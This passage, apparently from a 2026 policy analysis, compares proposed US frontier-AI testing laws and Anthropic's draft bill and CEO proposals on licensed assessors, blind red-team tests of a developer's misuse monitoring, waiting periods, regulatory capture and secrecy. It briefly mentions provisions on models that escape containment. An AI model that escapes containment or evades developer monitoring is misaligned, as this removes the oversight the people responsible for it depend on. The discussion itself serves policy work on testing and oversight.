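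Several provisions of the bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would have helped the outside testers of GPT-6 Astra. The assessor could ask for any records, staff or systems it reasonably needs. It would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it first. Each report would have to describe any important limit on the assessor's access.

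Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, was weaker. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and that developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. But Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) says that evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. Hashim did find improvements on FRONTIER, including the provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

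In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more than the draft had offered. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei wants mandatory tests by government agencies or "third-party organizations they license". Under his proposal, the government could block a model's release or even its internal use, and every frontier company would have to give embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.

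| Law or proposal | Separate roles | Scope from threat intelligence | Unaware defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (2025 text) | Requires outside evaluators, with exceptions | Partly, for the developer's security | Permits |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Permit | Lack | Permit |
| FRONTIER Act | Requires a licensed assessor | Lacks | Permits |
| Anthropic's draft | Requires evaluators, without a licence | Lacks | Permits |
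| Amodei's November proposals | Require licensed testers or a public agency, plus embedded evaluators | Lack | Permit |

Here "permits" means only that the known terms don't rule out a feature. None of these laws or proposals is known to require a blind test, which is the largest gap between them and TIBER.

The federal proposals set their scope by the severity of the harm. FRONTIER covers events that kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage, and Anthropic's draft uses similar figures. This approach suits capability evaluations, because tests based on past attackers can miss the worst dangers. It works less well for a misuse test, since the activist's theft of 140,000 records would fall far below either threshold.

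A FRONTIER assessor could still propose the activist scenario to check Tarnwick's monitoring, since a weakness that lets an activist through might also help someone more dangerous. Tarnwick could probably refuse, but the assessor's report would have to mention the refusal if it seriously limited the assessment. An embedded evaluator could also check that the control team hadn't quietly exempted the test accounts from monitoring.

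### Licences and waiting periods

TIBER has no general licence for testers, but the authority checks each firm and can stop a bank from hiring it. Anthropic's draft included neither a licence nor a check of this kind. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. A licence makes this harder, but a licensed firm can still be too lenient, so the power to reject a firm for a particular test would also be useful.

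Licensing assessors has an advantage over writing the tests into law. King argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that a bill that licenses assessors can adapt as models and testing methods change, because it doesn't fix detailed technical standards. That matters for a test like Tarnwick's, since a list of approved hacking exercises from early 2026 would have been out of date by autumn.

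Amodei's proposed waiting period could give testers the time they lack. After training a much stronger model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it for AI research and development, according to *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Tarnwick's announced test takes 42 days once contracts are in place, so it would fit within that period but not within the 14-day version that Anthropic has adopted for itself. Neither version bans selling the model, so lawmakers who want a test finished before release would have to require it.

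Gould and Bostock object that the wait would do little to slow AI overall. In the forecasting model they used, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months, because researchers keep using the previous model in the meantime. This is a serious objection if the wait is meant to slow AI, but it matters less if the purpose is to give outside evaluators six weeks with a model.

None of the federal proposals is law. The FRONTIER Act is pending in a House committee, according to LegiScan, and will lapse in early January unless the current Congress passes it. Democrats then take control of both chambers and may want stronger rules, but one of the academics Stanton interviewed expects President Trump to veto them.

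A federal law could also prevent states from ordering stricter tests. FRONTIER would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for auditing and independent verification of catastrophic risks. Amodei now opposes such broad limits and writes that federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

### Capture, cost and secrecy

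Critics worry that the companies under test will shape the rules to suit themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei agrees that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, but a company can also influence rules that bind it. The October draft, for example, would have made a dangerous model harder to block. Publicity helped, as Anthropic said after the criticism that it would revise the wording on state laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

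FRONTIER would have Congress's auditors report every year on whether the assessors are independent of the AI industry. The reports would reveal a lack of independence but might not prevent it, because each developer would still choose its own assessor. An authority could instead assign assessors by rotation, at least for the blind test. Developers would then lose testers who know their systems, so they could be allowed to keep familiar firms for the announced test.

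Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. Even if a full test cost $10 million, that would be a thousandth of the $10 billion in AI spending that brings a developer into FRONTIER's top tier. The same bill could ruin a small company, and compulsory testing might then protect the leaders from competition. FRONTIER's tiers largely avoid this problem, although a small developer with a dangerous model would escape the strictest checks.

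Finding enough qualified people is harder than finding the money. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a proposal by OpenAI because most of the institutions meant to assess developers didn't exist yet. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts that the bill would produce an "unprepared, underpowered office". The bill allows time for assessors to set up. The government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year to hire an assessor after the first suitable one gets its licence. If everyone used all that time, the first assessment would begin at least a year and a half after the bill became law. Companies that volunteered could start sooner, and a pilot with one or two of them would need only a small team of officials.

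A blind test has to stay secret while it runs, and some of its findings are dangerous to publish even afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne propose classifying the results of their exercises and sharing anonymised lessons with the participating companies. That would keep the details from attackers, but the public couldn't tell whether a developer had ignored a serious weakness, and the engineers who have to repair it might lack the clearance to read about it.

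FRONTIER's rules for its annual compliance audits are a better template. The developer publishes a redacted report, explains what kind of material it removed and why, and must send the government an unredacted copy. For a blind test, publication should also wait until the developer has had a fair chance to make repairs. The authority would need to set the publication date in advance, or a developer could keep the report secret by never finishing the repairs.
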